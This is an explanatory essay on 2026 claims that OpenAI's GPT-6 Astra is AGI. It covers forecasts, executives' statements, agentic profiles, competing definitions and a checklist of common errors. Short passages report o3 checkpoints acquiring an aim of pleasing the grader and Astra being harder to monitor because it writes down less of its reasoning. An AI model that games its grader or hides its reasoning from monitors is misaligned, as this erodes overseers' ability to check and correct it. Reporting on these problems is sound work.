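The first two forecasts come from Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Beating any human expert is close to Chalmers's AI+ and far short of his AI++. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is consistent with his 20% because a 50% chance by 2040 allows a smaller chance of something dramatic much sooner. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

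The two researchers agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different, so the outcome won't be much evidence of which of them is the better forecaster. Erdil gave an 80% chance that there would be no such explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave less than 50%. If there is none, the result would favour Erdil only moderately.

Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports the one-in-three forecast. Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen. His definition depends on what a system could do to a government, so a very capable but well-contained system might not meet it. His forecast also assumes that nobody slows down, so it is hard to judge if somebody does.

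In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people revised their forecasts in response to METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic. Similar revisions by several people are therefore weaker evidence than they look, because those people were partly reacting to the same report.

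Earlier forecasts have a poor record. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but none was built. In 1996, Yudkowsky used trends in hardware to predict a singularity by 2021, an argument he later abandoned. The period Vinge predicted doesn't end until 2030. The failed forecasts are a reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't show that present forecasts are wrong, since AI can now do much of the engineering in AI research and could do almost none in 1996.

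### "The takeoff has started"

Some people think the singularity has already begun. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was past the event horizon.

Altman's essay is closest to Kurzweil's claim, although "event horizon" suggests Vinge's and "takeoff" suggests Good's. Altman describes a smooth curve along which astonishing things keep becoming routine. He also predicts what AI will do in 2026 and 2027, which would make little sense past a horizon where forecasting fails. He mentions self-improvement, but calls AI's contribution to research at the time a "larval" version of it.

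The case for Good's claim is stronger now, because METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. This doubling of the rate could be an early part of a hyperbolic curve, but it could equally be a single shift from slower to faster exponential growth. On the hyperbolic curve, the growth rate doubles every time *x* doubles, and each doubling of *x* takes half as long as the last. If an explosion has begun and is roughly following that curve, the rate should double again soon, and the doubling after that should take even less time.

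## Assessing the 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

A claim that AGI has arrived is about systems that exist today, so people can check it now if they know what the claim means. Showing whether a takeoff has begun will take years of data.

In September 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made such claims about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Nvidia makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra.

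### What Huang and Brockman said

Huang wrote his post on X over the weekend after the release. He was responding to the news that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*). There were more than 100,000 of these chips, with 400,000 more to come (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Huang had already announced once that year that AGI had arrived, citing the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*).

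Brockman made his firmest remark on a call with reporters on the day of the release, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He did not declare Astra to be AGI on OpenAI's behalf (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). At the same briefing he said "I think it might be about this model" and left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

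The AGI Society cites a different source for "I do think we're there", an interview that Brockman gave before the launch, but he doesn't say it in that interview. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he says that "we're into the AGI era now" and expects a model to cross most people's threshold for AGI at about this time, though it might be the previous model, Astra or the next one.

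Neither man named a definition or a test, so reporters supplied definitions. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quotes OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A highly intelligent system that needed permission for every action could meet the second definition but not the first, which requires autonomy.

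Brockman may not have had either definition in mind. According to an account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he told reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing". He also said that it no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". His claim is best read as a personal opinion that Astra is somewhere near a vaguely defined threshold. Huang makes his claim without qualification and doesn't state what standard he is using.

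### Agentic profiles

Giving a system several ratings can avoid an argument over a single term such as "AGI". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* combines ratings for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality into an "agentic profile".

Efficacy is how much an agent can change its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter. An agent with limited effects in a simulation, such as a game that people can reset, rates E.1. The rating rises by one level if people carry out the agent's suggestions in the real world, and by two if the agent acts on the physical world directly. It also rises by one level if the agent's effects are substantial, and by two if it can reshape its environment. An agent that can only observe rates E.0 in any environment. By this standard, an AI that executes trades has more efficacy than one that only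 recommends them, even if both run on the same model.

| Scale | Waymo's self-driving car | Claude 3.5 with tools | ChatGPT-3.5 | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | G.2 | G.3 | G.3 | G.1 |
| Goal complexity | GC.4 | GC.4 | GC.3 | GC.2 |
| Efficacy | E.4 | E.3 | E.2 | E.1 |
| Autonomy | A.4 | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 |

No single ranking of these four systems makes sense. Waymo's car comes first or joint first on three scales, but it is less general than either language model. ChatGPT-3.5 can influence people through its answers but depends on them to act. Claude can also act directly by calling other software, so its efficacy is higher.

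The profiles are a good template for assessing Astra, but they have a large gap because no scale measures how well a system does its task. AlphaGo therefore has the lowest rating on three of the four scales, although it plays Go better than almost anyone alive. The profiles also leave out self-improvement, and their goal-complexity scale doesn't record who chose the goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a profile can change when developers give a model new tools or put it to a different use, so each profile needs a date and a description of the system.

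### Four systems, six properties

The next table uses the same approach for the six properties. Deep Blue stands for chess engines, Waymo's car for driverless cars, and ChatGPT-3.5 for chat models without tools. OpenAI reported the scores for Astra, and the AGI Society collected them.

| Property | Deep Blue | Waymo's car | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-6 Astra as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | At least the 99th percentile of chess players, as Morris and colleagues rate it | Fewer injury crashes than human drivers, in Waymo's own research | Competent at short essays and simple code, lower at most other tasks (2023 ratings) | 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath level and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Percentile among skilled adults: not known |
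| Generality | Chess only | Driving and navigation (G.2) | Many kinds of language task (G.3) | Mathematics, software, science, office programs and unfamiliar games. Share of all cognitive tasks: not known |
| Task execution | Plays a game to the end | Completes whole trips | Writes one answer and stops | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working by typed commands), 41.4% on AutomationBench (office work) |
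| Autonomy | Chooses every move, but people start and end the games | Drives without approval, and may ask remote staff for help (A.4) | A person starts each task and checks the answer (A.2) | Depends on the user's settings. Usual level in practice: not known |
| Source of goals | Its programmers | The passenger picks the destination, and Waymo sets the rest | The user's prompt | The user's request. Whether training added other aims: not known |
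| Self-improvement | None, since it only plays chess | None, since it only drives | Indirect at most, because a person has to run any code it writes | OpenAI's staff use it in their work. Effect on the next model: not known |

Astra is by far the most general of the four, but Deep Blue has the clearest claim to beating nearly everyone at its task, and the car has the clearest record of working without approval.

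Astra's benchmark scores can't fill the gap in the performance row because they don't show how it ranks against skilled adults. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest level, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Scores this close to the maximum mean that the tests have become too easy to measure the model. The ARC-AGI-3 score also comes from the more favourable of the two harnesses in which ARC Prize tested Astra.

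An unsuitable harness can also make a model look worse than it is. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year writing "skills", instructions that show models the right way to do things at the company. Many of these now make Astra perform worse, because it finds better methods without them. An evaluator who reused a harness full of instructions written for older models might therefore underrate Astra.

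OpenAI demonstrated Astra's range by having it format a legal contract, build a 3D game and book a tennis court. Fried lists other uses that the company advertises, including laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return from a wage statement. These examples are good evidence of variety, but OpenAI chose them, and a demonstration doesn't show how often Astra fails at the same task.

The autonomy row is easy to fill in wrongly because OpenAI's warnings about Astra concern what it is able to do. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Constantin reports that both versions OpenAI released block the most advanced of these abilities, so ordinary users can't use them.

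OpenAI says it trained Astra to stay within what the user intended, but that training doesn't rule out an unintended aim like the o3 checkpoints' aim of pleasing the grader. Checking for such aims has also become harder. Horne reports that more capable models can solve hard tasks while writing down less of their reasoning, and sometimes none. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, though Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

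The most concrete evidence on self-improvement concerns other models. OpenAI gave some of them a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Brockman also told Stratechery that one of the company's models helped design its Jalapeño chip. A month before a deadline, the engineers let the model keep finding improvements and didn't stop to understand each one, because they could verify that the design was correct. Many of the changes were ones they had planned but would never have got to. AI helped build better hardware for AI in this case, but this is evidence about Astra only if Astra was the model, and it doesn't show that each gain speeds up the next.

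### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, the AGI Society, which promotes research on AGI, published a comparison of Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence. It found no generally accepted test. The proposals go back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and they test very different abilities. In the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from its design. In the coffee test, a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Morris and colleagues would exclude the coffee test because the task is physical.

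The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for both the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. Astra would probably do at least as well in conversation as its predecessors, but that is an inference that still needs to be tested.

The comparison also includes ten tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They proposed that doing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI, and Marcus cited the tasks in his response to Huang. One is to master a new video game within hours, and another is to convert written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three others are to write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays and make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. To reach eight, a system would have to succeed at one or more of those three.

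A system that passed eight tasks would be hard to dismiss as narrow, but failing the test doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, since almost every person would fail it. Astra has made some progress towards the easier tasks. For example, it learned the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly, though these are much simpler than most commercial video games.

It also formalised and verified OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. A stronger internal model found the proof, but readers could easily have credited it to Astra because it came out within days of Huang's and Brockman's statements. The AGI Society rightly points out that abilities spread across several systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them. The result is excellent evidence of what OpenAI's AI can do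 in mathematics, but for Astra it is evidence only of skill at checking and formalising proofs.

### Verdicts under the main definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement, in order to judge claims like Huang's. The achievement can be doing tasks, replacing paid labour, reaching a level on a scale of capability, matching a human profile of abilities, or learning new skills efficiently. A sixth position is to count nothing as an achievement.

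The paper applies these definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, it finds the claim justified only under a definition based on task performance. The claim fails under the capability scale, the ability profile and the learning-based definition. It can't be judged under the economic definition without evidence about how much labour AI has replaced.

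Astra is far more capable than the systems in those sources, so the verdicts need updating. In this table, "not shown" means that the evidence doesn't establish the claim, though better evidence might.

| Definition | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: generality is enough | Yes | They already accepted the models of 2023 |
| Morris and colleagues, "Emerging AGI" | Yes | Weaker models qualified in 2023 |
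| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Not shown | Nobody has compared it with the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown, and probably no | It failed more than half of a set of office tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks on ten abilities | Not shown | It would need full marks for storing new memories, where GPT-5 scored zero |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people | Not shown | It learns small games this well, but most skills aren't like them |
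| Aguirre's full AGI | Almost certainly no | It would have to match the most capable people in autonomy, generality and intelligence |

The learning-based verdict has moved furthest since the 2025 evidence, because Astra's results on unfamiliar games remove one strong reason for saying no.

"Competent AGI" is probably the most interesting case, because it is closest to what many people mean by AGI. Astra must be well above the median skilled adult in mathematics and quite possibly in programming. Its score of 41.4% on AutomationBench doesn't show whether the same is true of office work, since skilled office workers might also find some of those tasks hard. Comparing Astra with them on the same tasks would be more informative than another benchmark score.

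Newer models haven't changed these verdicts. In Hong's test, neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The test covers only one kind of job, but both models are stronger than GPT-6 Astra, so their results make it hard to argue that GPT-6 Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Suppose a company plans to have Astra keep its books for two months, and two managers disagree about whether Astra is AGI. If one predicts that it will match the company's median bookkeeper and the other predicts that it will lose track of corrections and need constant help, they disagree about facts, and the trial will show who is right. If both expect it to complete 60% of the work unaided but only one would call that AGI, they disagree about what "AGI" means, which the trial can't resolve.

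Most of the differences in the table of verdicts come partly from different definitions of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig don't require full marks for anything, so they could accept all of Astra's scores and still disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues. Whether an AGI has to be free to act without approval is also a matter of definition. But it is a factual question whether Astra can do most office jobs, whether skill at learning small games carries over to learning a trade, and whether training has given Astra an aim that nobody intended.

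Some arguments are about both definitions and facts. In the Stratechery interview, the interviewer suggests to Brockman that AGI has some connection to learning, and asks whether writing things down is enough or whether a model has to learn continuously. Brockman regards the way memory works as a detail, as long as the system can learn from its user and adapt. The two could agree about how Astra works and still define AGI differently. But whether a system that relies on notes gets better at a job over six months, as a new employee would, is a factual question.

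The wording of a question can greatly change experts' forecasts. In one survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which sounds like almost the same event, the experts gave even odds by 2116, 69 years later.

Aguilera Briones recommends identifying the unstated choices in a definition before arguing about whether a system meets it. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side is allowed. Huang's claim specifies none of these either, and without a comparison group or tasks, no result could count against it.

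The same framework includes the questions of who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this and who may revise it. OpenAI wrote the charter's definition and sells Astra, and Nvidia sells the chips. Outsiders can verify particular scores, as ARC Prize did, but nobody has the job of certifying AGI, and OpenAI can revise its definition whenever it likes. Aguilera Briones compares this to a company writing the safety standard for its own products. The standard might be good, but the public has reason to want someone else to check it.

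One person chose the definitions, scored them and carried out the demonstration, so others still need to test the framework. Even so, its questions are useful because they make it harder to treat an executive's opinion as a measurement.

### Whether to give a verdict at all

Some critics think nobody should try to decide whether a system is AGI. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the concept is value-laden, because choosing which abilities count as intelligence means deciding what matters and to whom. They want the people affected to have a say in those choices. Aguilera Briones similarly draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept. Such terms, which are common in politics and art, combine description with approval, so more evidence doesn't settle arguments about them.

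This is a good objection to an unqualified verdict. If a list of cognitive tasks includes plenty of programming but no comforting of a frightened patient, a system could pass as general because of what whoever wrote it valued. But values mostly enter when people choose the tasks and the pass mark. A school may care more about essays than arithmetic, but whether a pupil can do long division is still a fact. Evaluators can publish their list, let others challenge it, and then report whether Astra passes.

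Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make a different objection in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They regard "artificial intelligence" itself as a marketing term, and talk of AGI as part of the hype that sells it. The events of September give them some support. AInauten's *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release* reports that Sam Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" days before the launch. Brockman then used the term to close the launch briefing. Siegler concludes that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it this way.

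A company's interest in selling its AI system is a reason to check its claim of AGI, but it doesn't make the claim false. If independent evaluators refused to discuss AGI, many customers and legislators would hear only the companies' view. Evaluators serve them better by testing the claim and giving an answer such as "yes if generality is enough, but not shown for most paid work".

The critics are right that people can often do without the word "AGI". A hospital that wants to use Astra for billing needs to know how accurately it handles bills, how often it gets stuck, what it may do without approval and who is responsible for its mistakes. The hospital would learn almost nothing about these from knowing whether Astra is AGI.

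### A checklist of common errors

| Error | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Announcing AGI without a standard | The claim names no definition, comparison group or test |
| Turning an opinion into a declaration | "For me personally" or "might" appears in the full quotation but not in the headline |
| Crediting one system with another's result | The result came from an internal model, an earlier version or a team of agents |
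| Comparing scores from different conditions | The scores come without the harness, computing budget or number of tries |
| Mistaking skill in one field for generality | All the evidence comes from mathematics, programming or games |
| Choosing a weak comparison group | The claim is "better than humans", but the humans weren't specialists or had no tools |
| Confusing ability with permission | The claim says how long an agent ran unattended but not how often it finished correctly |
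| Treating a complicated plan as a self-set goal | The final aim appears in the prompt or in the developer's instructions |
| Treating AI-written code as recursive self-improvement | The evidence is a share of code or tasks, with nothing about whether each gain speeds the next |
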